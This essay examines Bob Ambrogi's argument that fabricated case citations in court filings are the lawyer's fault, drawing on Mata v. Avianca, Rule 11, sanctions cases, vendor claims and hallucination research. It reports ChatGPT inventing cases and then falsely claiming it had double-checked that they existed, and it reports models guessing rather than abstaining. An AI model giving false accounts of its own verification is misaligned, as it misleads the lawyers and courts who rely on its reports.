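# Bob Ambrogi's view that fabricated court citations are the lawyer's fault, not the AI's

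## How invented cases reach a court, and what lawyers must check

A fabricated citation is a reference in a court filing to a case that does not exist, or an invented quotation from a real one. Such citations have become a familiar problem in American courts since 2023. A lawyer, or a person representing themselves, asks an AI system for legal support. The system produces a hallucination (false output presented as fact), and the user files it. Judges have responded with sanctions, or penalties for misconduct, such as fines, struck filings and removal from the case. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 such matters, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026.

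Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and legal journalist, has argued since May 2023 that fabricated citations are the fault of lawyers who did not read and check what they filed. He has written LawSites, a blog on legal technology, since 2002, and hosts the LawNext podcast. He was previously editor-in-chief of The National Law Journal and of Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly, and he also represents news organizations. His argument assumes that a careful reader can catch these errors and that the professional duties involved are older than ChatGPT.

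### Why a language model invents a case

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain why this training produces falsehoods even if every sentence in the text is true. (Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.) A model learns recurring patterns, such as spelling and grammar, very well, but it can't work out a detail that appears once or never, such as a stranger's birthday, because the detail follows no pattern.

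In their proof, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as true when the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They proved that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, provided that false statements far outnumber true ones and that the model's probabilities roughly match its training text. Birthdays meet the first condition because each has 364 wrong answers. In a simplified setting, they also proved a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This minimum applies to a model after its first stage of training, before developers work on reducing such errors.

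The form of a case citation hardly varies: two party names, a volume, a page, a court, and a year. But which parties go with which page is arbitrary, and for most decisions few texts repeat it. A model can therefore get the form exactly right and the content wrong. The legal evidence fits this explanation. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models hallucinated least often about Supreme Court cases, which are widely discussed, and most often about cases from district courts, the lowest level of federal court.

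In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example very close to an invented case. They asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible computer science title, a university and a year, but all the titles and years were wrong. None of the chatbots had searched the web. Searching reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them.

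A cautious assistant would have answered "I don't know." Developers, however, mostly compare models by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, which gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, while a guess has a chance of scoring. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. If each wrong answer lost three points and each right one gained one, guessing would raise a model's expected score only if it had a better than 75 percent chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues want evaluations to state such penalties openly.

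Demir tested whether language models guess when asked about legal authority. The models read passages from real court opinions in which the holding of a cited case, meaning what that court decided, was blanked out, and they had to pick the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right answer with a holding from another case, so that "none of these" became correct. The six models tested still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those items. They were mostly inexpensive models running with little reasoning, so the range is a poor guide to how the strongest systems would perform.

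### What a citation does, and how to check one

American courts decide cases largely on the basis of earlier decisions. A lawyer who argues that the law supports a client must cite the relevant statute or decision so that the judge and the opponent can find and read it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) equates fabricating a citation with pointing to made-up law to win the case.

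The invented case *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* shows how a citation works. The lawyers who relied on it gave its location as 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The numbers refer to volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, at page 1339. The parenthesis gives the court, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the year. Anyone can look up the numbers in CourtListener, a free database from the nonprofit Free Law Project, or in a subscription service such as Westlaw. That page is part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court, as Judge P. Kevin Castel noted in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of June 2023.

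Looking up a citation's numbers reveals an invented case, or a real name attached to another case's numbers. Other errors show up only when someone reads the decision. Liu and colleagues found filings that gave a wrong page reference, quoted words that do not appear in the cited decision, or cited a real case for a point it does not support. In one filing, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision for a defamation rule it does not contain. Free checking also has limits, because some citations consist of a Westlaw number, which a person without a subscription may have no easy way to look up.

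### The duties that existed before AI

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes whoever signs a filing responsible for this checking. By presenting a paper to a federal court, a lawyer or self-represented litigant certifies that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing the law. The signer must base that belief on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Many states have a similar rule, and the Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02* follows the federal rule almost word for word.

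A lawyer does not break the rule merely by reading the cases and drawing the wrong conclusion. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a paper after learning that it has no merit also breaks the rule. A law firm normally shares responsibility for a violation by one of its lawyers.

Rule 11 does not specify what a reasonable inquiry into a citation involves. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set a minimum in *Park v. Kim* in January 2024, after a lawyer filed a brief that cited only two decisions, one of which ChatGPT had invented. The judges held that the rule requires lawyers at least to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on. They could think of no other way to ensure that an argument had a basis in existing law, and they referred the lawyer to the court's grievance panel.

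Each state also adopts rules of professional conduct for its lawyers, which add other duties. Under the duty of candor, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of law to a court, and must correct an important one already made. A lawyer who cites a fake case believing it is real has not knowingly made a false statement, but must correct it on learning the truth. The duty of competence requires thoroughness and preparation, and since 2012 the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organization, has read it to include keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Most states have adopted this requirement. Lawyers who supervise others must also make reasonable efforts to see that junior colleagues and nonlawyer assistants meet the same standards.

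In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory because the states make the binding rules. The committee expected lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and cannot do, but not to become experts in AI. How much checking a lawyer owes depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not have to reread every contract it summarizes. The committee was stricter about court filings, for which lawyers must review AI output, including the citations, and correct its errors before submitting it.

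### Mata v. Avianca

The case that made the problem widely known predates all of this guidance. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, an international air travel treaty that sets a two-year limit for filing suit. Mata's lawyers, at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused that limit.

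Steven Schwartz did the research and the writing. He had always practiced in state courts and was not admitted to this federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers. The firm's research service gave Schwartz only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot not built for legal research, which he had never used before and took to be "like a super search engine". He first asked it for an argument, and the reply contained no case law. When he then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, "the chatbot complied by making them up," as Castel put it.

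LoDuca signed the result under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1, 2023. He had checked it for flow and grammar but had read none of the cases. On March 15 Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither of them withdrew the filing.

Castel searched for the cases himself and could not find several of them. On April 11 he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of eight decisions or have the suit dismissed, and the next day he added a ninth. LoDuca got an extension by telling the court that he was on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was the one away. On April 25 LoDuca filed an affidavit, again written by Schwartz, with copies or excerpts of eight decisions, and said he could not locate the ninth. The affidavit mentioned an unnamed "online database" but not ChatGPT. Castel called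 the legal analysis in the attached text of *Varghese* "gibberish". The text opens as a claim over one man's death, turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion.

On May 4 Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Schwartz made the first admission on May 25, in an affidavit that included screenshots of ChatGPT answers describing the cases as real. The lawyers eventually acknowledged that ChatGPT had generated six of the decisions. On June 22, after a hearing, Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to send his ruling to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion.

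Castel opened his ruling by saying that good lawyers take help from junior colleagues, law students and databases, and that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool". But the lawyer who signs a filing is still responsible for checking it. In November 2025, a judge of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, notified filers that they may use generative AI but must verify every source they cite.

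Castel could penalize the lawyers only if he found bad faith, because Avianca had not asked for sanctions and judges in that circuit must meet that standard when they raise sanctions themselves. If Avianca had filed its own motion, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the paper, and after that an unreasonable filing would have been enough for sanctions. Castel therefore focused mostly on what the lawyers did after others questioned the cases. He wrote that sloppy research alone would have made Schwartz's conduct merely unreasonable. But Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. He had also told the court that ChatGPT only supplemented his research, when it was the sole source of his substantive arguments. LoDuca had avoided learning the facts and had lied about the vacation.

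Ambrogi reported the ruling on LawSites that June without adding an argument of his own. He wrote that, according to the judge, the lawyers might have escaped sanctions if they had admitted the truth soon after Avianca raised its doubts. Castel's own wording was more guarded. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had. Ambrogi's short report left out a finding that bears directly on the duty to read. Castel held that LoDuca had already acted in bad faith on March 1, two weeks before anyone questioned the cases, by signing that day's filing without any inquiry while knowing that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law.

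## Ambrogi's argument that the lawyer failed

Ambrogi published his column on LawNext, the website that carries LawSites, in the last week of May 2023, after Schwartz had admitted using ChatGPT but before Castel held the hearing. He opened by asking whether the Avianca case was about the failings of AI or of the lawyers, and he chose the lawyers. To him, the case was about plain competence, the caution and common sense that any legal work requires. He rejected the readings that it warns against generative AI or against lawyers who don't understand technology.

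### The grounds he gave

Schwartz swore that he had never used ChatGPT for legal research before and so did not know its content could be false. Ambrogi argued that the duty of technology competence, which forty states had adopted by then, requires lawyers to know such things. He wrote that in the cases that had applied the duty, claiming ignorance had never helped lawyers avoid sanctions.

He gave one example, the 2014 Delaware case *James v. National Financial*, in which a lawyer faced sanctions for misconduct in e-discovery, the exchange of electronic evidence between the two sides. The lawyer confessed to not being computer literate and needing a secretary's help to turn on the computer. The court replied that "technological incompetence is not an excuse for discovery misconduct", citing the duty Delaware had recently adopted.

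*James* supports Ambrogi's answer to the excuse, although a single case is weak evidence for "never". The case fits his overall reading less well. The Delaware lawyer's failing was technological, because handling electronic evidence takes some understanding of computers, but Schwartz didn't need to understand language models to look up a court decision.

Ambrogi also argued that the lawyers should have known about the risk from the press. He pointed to six months of "almost hyperbolic" coverage of generative AI, much of it about hallucination, and concluded that every lawyer in the United States should have at least a loose awareness of the problem. The dates weaken this argument a little, because LoDuca filed the paper on March 1 and roughly half of those six months came after that. The later coverage does make the lawyers' next actions harder to excuse, since they stood by the cases for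 weeks after Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find them.

In his column, Ambrogi argued most forcefully about how Schwartz checked his results. Schwartz had come to suspect that the cases were not real, and he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. The answer was yes, with the full citation repeated. When he asked for the source, the reply contained an apology for earlier confusion and a statement that double-checking had confirmed the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, the answer was that they were real and in the same databases.

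Ambrogi thought common sense should have stopped Schwartz there. Anyone who suspects a source is giving false information should check it against a different source, and plenty of case law is free online. Schwartz could have started by typing the citation into a browser. Ambrogi found it even harder to explain how the lawyers then gave the court a text of *Varghese*, and he wondered whether Schwartz had gone back to ChatGPT to get it.

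Finally, Ambrogi argued that the lawyer had broken what he called the cardinal rule, that a lawyer never cites a case without having read it. His advice was to "read it before you rely on it," whether the case came from ChatGPT or a learned treatise.

This rule is the strongest part of the column, but the *Varghese* text shows a gap in it. A chatbot that can invent a citation can also invent the opinion, and a hurried lawyer could read that opinion and feel that the duty was done. The rule protects a court only if the lawyer reads the case in a source independent of the one that suggested it. Ambrogi's complaint about asking ChatGPT to verify its own output supplies this condition, though he did not connect the two points.

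### Technology competence or plain competence

Ambrogi used the duty of technology competence to show that Schwartz should have known better. He then wrote that the case was "not even a cautionary tale about technological incompetence". On its face this is inconsistent, because he relied on the duty and then treated it as irrelevant.

The column makes better sense if the duty applies only to Schwartz's excuse, which was that he did not know ChatGPT could make up cases. His fault was citing cases he had not read. A lawyer in 1990 who copied a wrong citation from a textbook without reading the case would have committed the same fault without using a computer.

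On that reading, however, Ambrogi did not need the duty of technology competence. If lawyers must read every case they cite, Schwartz's ignorance that chatbots invent cases would have been no excuse even if no newspaper had ever mentioned it. Publicity matters more to how severely a court should treat the lawyer, because filing unread cases from a source known to be unreliable is worse than filing them from a source the lawyer honestly trusts.

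### Answering for a filing and causing the error

Fabricated citations can be a failing of both the AI and the lawyer, though Ambrogi opened by asking readers to choose between the two. An accountant who signs a tax return is responsible for the figures even if faulty software added them up wrongly, but the software is still faulty. Likewise, the lawyer's responsibility for the filing does not show that the AI tool worked properly.

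All of Ambrogi's reasons support the claim that the lawyer is responsible. *James* concerns whether a lawyer may plead ignorance to a court. The rule about reading cases applies to every source, good or bad, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT is a good one.

Two of Ambrogi's grounds even count against the claim that the tool did not fail. The press coverage could put lawyers on notice only because ChatGPT was known to produce false statements. Ambrogi quoted the exchange about *Varghese* to show how foolish Schwartz had been, and it does show that. But it also shows ChatGPT giving false answers to direct questions, including a false statement that it had double-checked, while Schwartz was trying, however badly, to find out the truth.

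The cause of the error does not settle the matter in Ambrogi's favor either. The invented decisions would not have reached the court if Schwartz or LoDuca had looked for the cases in a database, or if ChatGPT had answered that it knew of no such cases. The lawyers differ from ChatGPT in owing a duty to the court. LoDuca vouched for the paper by signing it, which ChatGPT cannot do. That is a good reason to sanction a lawyer, but it leaves open whether the product was defective or its maker careless.

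Ambrogi called the cases "bogus" and wrote that ChatGPT had hallucinated them, so he did not claim that it had worked properly. One can therefore read his conclusion as advice to lawyers about which lesson to draw. That advice is sensible, because a lawyer cannot fix a chatbot but can read a case. But his closing statement that the story is not a warning about "the dangers of new technology" is a broader claim, and none of his reasons support it.

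### February 2024: the "lazy and incompetent"

Nine months later Ambrogi was less patient. After courts in Massachusetts and Missouri dealt with invented cases in the same week, he began his LawNext post by suggesting that generative AI might "weed out the lazy and incompetent lawyers". He wrote that, after all the publicity for *Mata*, one would think most lawyers had learned not to rely on ChatGPT for legal research without checking the results. He also discussed the story, under a title that began "Not Again!", on Legaltech Week (2024), the weekly show where he and other journalists talk about legal technology.

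The Massachusetts case, *Smith v. Farwell*, is a good test of his argument because the lawyer who paid the fine had not used AI. He had filed four memoranda opposing motions to dismiss his client's suit. Some of the citations "seemed amiss" to Judge Brian A. Davis of the state's Superior Court, who spent several hours looking for the cases and could not find three of them. At a hearing, the lawyer had no idea where they had come from, and Davis ordered him to explain in writing.

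The lawyer's letter attributed the citations to an unidentified "AI system" that someone in his office had used. Davis meanwhile found a fourth invented case and called another hearing. The lawyer said at that hearing that two recent law graduates and an associate had prepared the papers, and that he had not known that the associate used AI or that AI systems could produce false information. Like LoDuca, he had reviewed the drafts for style, grammar and flow but had not checked the citations.

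Davis found the lawyer's explanation truthful and his apology sincere, and accepted that he had not knowingly cited fake cases. He still fined the lawyer $2,000, payable to the court, for violating the Massachusetts version of Rule 11. Davis wrote that "no inquiry is not a reasonable inquiry," because the lawyer had known that he was not checking the citations and had not made sure that anyone else did.

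The ruling strongly supports the claim that a lawyer is responsible for a filing. The man who paid had not invented the cases or asked a chatbot for them. He was held responsible only because he presented papers he had not checked. The ruling also supports Ambrogi's claim that ignorance does not protect a lawyer from sanctions.

It gives less support to his point about publicity. In May 2023 he had written that every American lawyer should by then have some awareness of the risk, but Davis accepted that a practicing lawyer had been unaware of it when he filed. Davis predicted that ignorance would become a less credible defense, and probably a less successful one, as the dangers became better known, which implies that it still carried some weight in early 2024. He also contrasted the lawyer's openness with the way the *Mata* lawyers had made their mistake worse.

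Ambrogi's remark about weeding out bad lawyers began with "maybe" and reads more as exasperation than as a forecast. A $2,000 fine does not remove anyone from the profession. The remark also did not fit the week's other case, *Kruse v. Karlen* in Missouri, because the person who filed the invented citations was representing himself, as Ambrogi acknowledged.

### May and June 2025: "When will lawyers learn?"

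By May 2025 Ambrogi was wearily sarcastic about the subject. In another LawNext post he called the pattern "distressingly familiar" and proposed a compulsory course for lawyers on how to avoid being the next to make headlines for AI hallucinations. He reported two new cases, one involving lawyers from Ellis George and the large international firm K&L Gates, and the other, *Ko v. Li*, from Toronto.

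In *Ko v. Li*, Judge Fred Myers of the Ontario Superior Court found that lawyer Jisuh Lee's written argument cited two cases that did not exist. When he asked whether she had used AI, she said that her office did not usually do so and that she would check with her clerk. She could not produce the cases or correct the citations. After the hearing, Myers found that she had also cited a third nonexistent case and a real case that stood for the opposite of what she had cited it for.

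Myers thought it obvious that lawyers must "read cases before submitting them to a court". At the very least, he added, a lawyer must not submit cases that do not exist or that contradict the lawyer's argument. He ordered Lee to show why he should not hold her in contempt of court and gave her the chance to explain what had happened.

The Ontario ruling does not bind American lawyers, but it closely matches Ambrogi's cardinal rule. Myers said only that the document "may have been created by AI", and the duty he described applied whether or not it was. The case that stood for the opposite proposition also shows why the rule must require lawyers to read the cases they cite as well as look up the citations.

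A US appeals court has since taken the same position. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a law firm's newsletter, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* over nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations that they had defended as typing errors. The judges wrote that confirming that citations are real and roughly on the subject is not enough, and that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason."

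Ambrogi ended his May 2025 post by writing that AI tools may help with brainstorming but do not replace traditional legal research or checking citations. His February 2024 warning had been about ChatGPT. This one covered AI tools in general, and the California lawyers had used products built for legal research as well as a chatbot.

In 2023 Ambrogi cited the publicity as proof that Schwartz should have known. In 2025 he listed ethics opinions, judges' warnings and many articles, and complained that lawyers were still filing invented cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says its writer covered the problem in January 2024 and again in May 2025 because some lawyers had not learned from their colleagues' mistakes. The institute's technology scholars predicted in January 2026 that a lawyer would file invented cases again that year, and one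 did. Continued errors after so many warnings make a plea of ignorance harder to believe. They also suggest that telling lawyers to use common sense does not prevent the errors, and Ambrogi's early columns offered little else on prevention.

In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (June 2025), Ambrogi reviewed a program that checks a document's citations against the CourtListener database. He referred to "lawyers-who-should-know-better" and put the number of known cases at 160 or more. When he ran the program on the filing from *Mata*, it marked all the invented cases as invalid in about 50 seconds. It also caught the few fake citations he had slipped into one of his own old appellate briefs.

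The program also raised false alarms, rejecting genuine cases that had only a Westlaw number and rejecting *Detroit Free Press v. U.S. Department of Justice* because Ambrogi's brief had abbreviated the department's name. He preferred a tool that erred on the side of caution. He still wrote that lawyers should read every source they cite, make sure it is what they present it to be, and always run a citation checker as a final failsafe. A year later, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentioned the same two remedies in passing, automated checkers and "actually locating and reading the case."

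### From July 2025 to June 2026

Ambrogi did not sound hostile to AI. In July 2025, in *Today on Legaltech Week* (2025), he advertised an episode with four new hallucination stories, including one about a fictitious filing by a federal judge. The episode would also consider whether not using AI had become malpractice for lawyers.

In September 2025, Ambrogi chose a story about courts criticizing lawyers who had failed to notice their opponents' fake citations, according to the episode list of LawNext Media's *Legaltech Week*. This extends the duty to check beyond a lawyer's own papers. The ABA Journal reports a similar case from Minneapolis, *Nuvola v. Wright*, in which the court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the other side's nonexistent cases. The court wrote that lawyers should do a basic check of each other's citations, but it did not sanction the lawyer because he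 had cited no fake cases.

Ambrogi gave a softer account in December 2025, in LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). By then he was citing more than 650 known cases. He wrote that law firm partners faced "an uncomfortable quandary" because they must sign papers without knowing whether someone on their team has used AI. In many of the sanctions cases, he explained, the partners did not know that anyone had used it. Some lawyers had used tools from sources they trusted and assumed there was no risk.

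The lawyer in *Smith v. Farwell* had been in that position, and in February 2024 Ambrogi had told his story as one of laziness and incompetence. The later post may have been more sympathetic partly because Ambrogi was reporting on a new product, and much of the sympathy for partners came from Jacqueline Schafer, the chief executive of the company selling it. Schafer also told him that many AI citation errors "are not easy to spot with the human eye", which is hard to reconcile with his 2023 advice to drop the citation in a browser. In the post, he neither endorsed nor disputed her remark, and he did not withdraw his view that whoever signs a filing must answer for it.

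LawNext's *The 10 Legal Tech Trends That Defined 2025*, Ambrogi's January 2026 review of the year, did not list fabricated citations among the ten. It did include an October 2025 study by the benchmarking company Vals AI, which suggested that both legal products and general AI models could now do legal research at least as accurately as human lawyers. Eight months earlier, Ambrogi had written that AI tools were no substitute for traditional research. The study weakens that statement, but lawyers still have a duty to read what they cite, however reliable the source.

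Evidence that lawyers know of the risk has also grown since 2023, when Ambrogi could only point to press coverage. LawNext's *Legal Industry Reaches AI Tipping Point* (March 2026) reported a survey by the software company SurePoint Technologies in which 81 percent of law firm leaders said there was concern in their firms about the reliability and risk of generative AI. A lawyer who claimed not to know of the risk in 2026 would be much less believable than Schwartz was.

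On June 2, 2026, Ambrogi brought to *Legaltech Week* a story about a new Florida Supreme Court rule on AI hallucinations that applies to all the state's courts. His choice of the story doesn't show what he thinks of the rule. His clearest recent statement of his own view is still from June 2025, when he said that lawyers should read every source they cite and then run a checker.

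## Whether the AI tool shares the blame

Ambrogi first argued that the technology is not to blame when he wrote about ChatGPT. That claim is harder to defend for legal research tools. Companies sell these to lawyers for finding law, and some once advertised that their products did not hallucinate. A false answer from such a tool has the same confident tone and neat citations as a true one. A lawyer who files it unchecked is still careless, but the product and its advertising both helped cause the mistake.

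### What the vendors promised

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist who keeps a database of court decisions on AI hallucinations, looked up vendors' old web pages for LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* in June 2026. Casetext, which first developed the AI assistant CoCounsel, had written that CoCounsel "does not make up facts" because it answered only from reliable sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext in August 2023, wrote that its own Westlaw product avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content.

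LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations covered only "linked" ones, which a user could click to open the source. It meant that the cited case existed, but not that the answer described the case correctly, and a busy reader could easily miss the difference. LexisNexis later replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title of the blog post explaining the claim.

Charlotin had expected the advertising to be worse. The Thomson Reuters page also told lawyers to check the sources, and he found little evidence that Harvey, another legal AI company, had promised error-free output. But he examined only written advertising, and he thinks salespeople and trainers were probably more optimistic. One lawyer, explaining a filing to a court, described being wary of AI because of "horror stories". The vendor Eve then gave presentations at the lawyer's firm and assured its lawyers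 that safeguards would minimize hallucinations.

That lawyer had heard about the risk, as Ambrogi said every lawyer should have, but the vendor's assurances then weakened the warning. The lawyer still had a duty to check, because minimizing a risk does not eliminate it. Another lawyer told a court about relying on LexisNexis's "explicit assurance of citation accuracy" and still had to pay a $3,500 fine.

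### The Stanford study

Magesh, Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They released a first version in May 2024 and the journal version a year later. They wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered their plan in advance. They put the questions to three legal tools and to GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and graded the answers by hand. The legal tools were Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters.

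All three legal tools used retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database for documents that seem to match the question, then passes them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. The search may return a passage that resembles the question but comes from the wrong state or from an overruled decision, and the model may misread even the right document.

The team counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, which covers much more than invented cases. In one test, they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The answer named a real case that another judge had decided. That answer was wrong, but it could still have met LexisNexis's promise about linked citations.

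Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17 percent. The Westlaw tool was accurate on 42 percent and hallucinated on 33 percent. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three.

These figures contradict the vendors' broader claims, but they do not mean that a third of Westlaw's answers cited invented cases. The team also designed the questions to expose weaknesses, so the rates may overstate errors in everyday work. The kind of error matters as much to Ambrogi's argument as the rate, because a lawyer could have caught the error in the Wilgarten answer only by reading the case.

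### Ambrogi's coverage in May and June 2024

The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool. In a LawNext post that May, Ambrogi called the comparison unfair because Practical Law is a collection of guides, checklists and templates, whereas Lexis+ AI was built for general legal research. He also pointed out that the study twice quoted Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, saying on Ambrogi's podcast that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Dahn had been talking about the Westlaw tool, which the team did not test. The journal version correctly links the quotation to that tool.

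Ambrogi's objection was fair, but he also printed a reply from Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor on the team. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, and Ho said the refusals showed how little outsiders could learn about such products. Thomson Reuters answered that the team had used Practical Law for an unintended task. Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, told Ambrogi the error rate was much lower in the company's own analysis. He added that the study's definition of hallucination was broad and that the company had released a better version of Lexis+ AI in late April.

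On June 1, LexisNexis published *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), which advertised that its tool gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. The advertisement relied on the comparison Ambrogi had criticized.

Thomson Reuters then gave the team access to the Westlaw tool, and the retest produced the 33 percent figure. Ambrogi reported on LawNext in June that the product "did not fare well". He included the team's suggestion that the length of its answers was one reason. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more statements that could be false and took longer to check.

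In both posts Ambrogi treated the product's accuracy as something readers needed to know. He did not suggest that the errors were unimportant because lawyers must read the cases anyway. This fits the narrower version of his view, that a lawyer is responsible for errors in a filing whatever caused them. It is hard to reconcile with his 2023 statement that the Avianca story was no warning about new technology, because one bad answer in three from a leading legal product is a reason for such a warning.

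The podcast interview also complicates his argument that publicity put lawyers on notice. A lawyer who listened to LawNext in February 2024 to keep up with technology would have heard a Westlaw executive say that made-up cases had become rare. Ambrogi ended his May post with the study's criticism that vendors published no test results, which made it hard for lawyers to supervise the tools. In 2024, then, the vendors held much of the information that lawyers needed to meet their duty of technology competence.

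### Error rates since the study

The Stanford figures are now out of date, since the team finished its first round of tests in April 2024 and both companies have since released new products. Charlotin thinks it is foolish to cite the study against vendors in 2026, because legal tools and general models have both become much more accurate. The 2025 Vals AI study that Ambrogi included in his review of the year supports the same conclusion.

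Errors still reach the courts. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. A lawyer used CoCounsel to prepare a brief, apparently after August 2025, and left staff to check it. The brief cited real cases but included some false quotations. The judges held that the duties of competence and candor "apply no matter the tools attorneys use".

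Thomson Reuters has advertised accuracy of over 95 percent for professional legal AI. Lawyers would still need to check the citations, because if each one had a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a brief with 27 citations would have about a 75 percent chance of containing at least one error.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks general AI models factual questions and measures how often they give a wrong answer when they could have declined to answer. In its results from October and November 2026, some leading models did so far more often than others.

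This is not a test of legal research, and the measure leaves out every question the models got right. Still, such wide differences suggest that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess. If so, a company that releases a model prone to guessing bears some responsibility for the false answers, even though a lawyer must catch them before filing.

### Ellis George and K&L Gates

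In the California case that Ambrogi reported in May 2025, the law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented a homeowner's trust and its trustee, Jacquelyn Lacey, in a suit against the insurer State Farm. The firms had to submit a short brief on April 14 to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle disputes over evidence. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, had a trial scheduled to start the same day.

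Copeland sent the K&L Gates lawyers an outline with case citations. He said in a sworn statement attached to Wilner's order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) that he had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision's AI features and Google's Gemini. He had not told his colleagues. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using legal AI tools without special training, but this did not help because they trusted an outline from a partner they knew well. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

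Wilner found that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cases did not exist. He had noticed two problems on his first reading and emailed the lawyers. They sent back a corrected brief the same day, without mentioning AI, and it still contained about half a dozen errors. Wilner thought this second filing was perhaps the worst part of their conduct.

No one established which tool had erred, or whether all the errors came from a tool. Copeland swore that he did not know whether a tool had given him false information or he had miscopied his research. Wilner blamed the lawyers' reliance on AI without singling out a product. The case is therefore poor evidence that CoCounsel or Westlaw invented a decision. A judge in a sanctions hearing examines what the lawyers did, and often nobody needs to find out how the software failed.

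Wilner struck the briefs, denied the plaintiff's request for evidence and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. Ambrogi described the whole sum as the defendant's legal fees, but $26,100 of it covered Wilner's fees, which State Farm had paid in advance. Wilner called the affair "a collective debacle" and did not penalize any individual lawyer.

Ambrogi faulted the lawyers for not checking, and the facts support him, especially since Wilner had given them a second chance. But his question about when lawyers would learn does not fit Copeland well, because Copeland had already read the California State Bar's guidance on AI. He knew he had to double-check his sources and, with a trial about to begin, did not do so.

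### Overreliance, time pressure and the cost of checking

In Above the Law's *Hallucinations Here, Hallucinations There, Hallucinations Everywhere* (2025), lawyer and blogger Stephen Embry agreed that lawyers must read the cases they cite, but he objected to the usual complaint of "Stupid, lazy lawyers". Clients who know that AI can produce an answer in seconds may refuse to pay for hours of reading. Lawyers have billable-hour targets, and a partner may hint that an associate should skip work that nobody will pay for.

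Embry also admitted that, before AI, he had routinely cited cases for familiar legal standards without reading them in full. If many lawyers did the same, they were breaking Ambrogi's cardinal rule long before ChatGPT. They seldom got caught, because a citation copied from another brief nearly always led to a real case. AI made this habit much more dangerous, which is a reason to blame both the habit and the tool.

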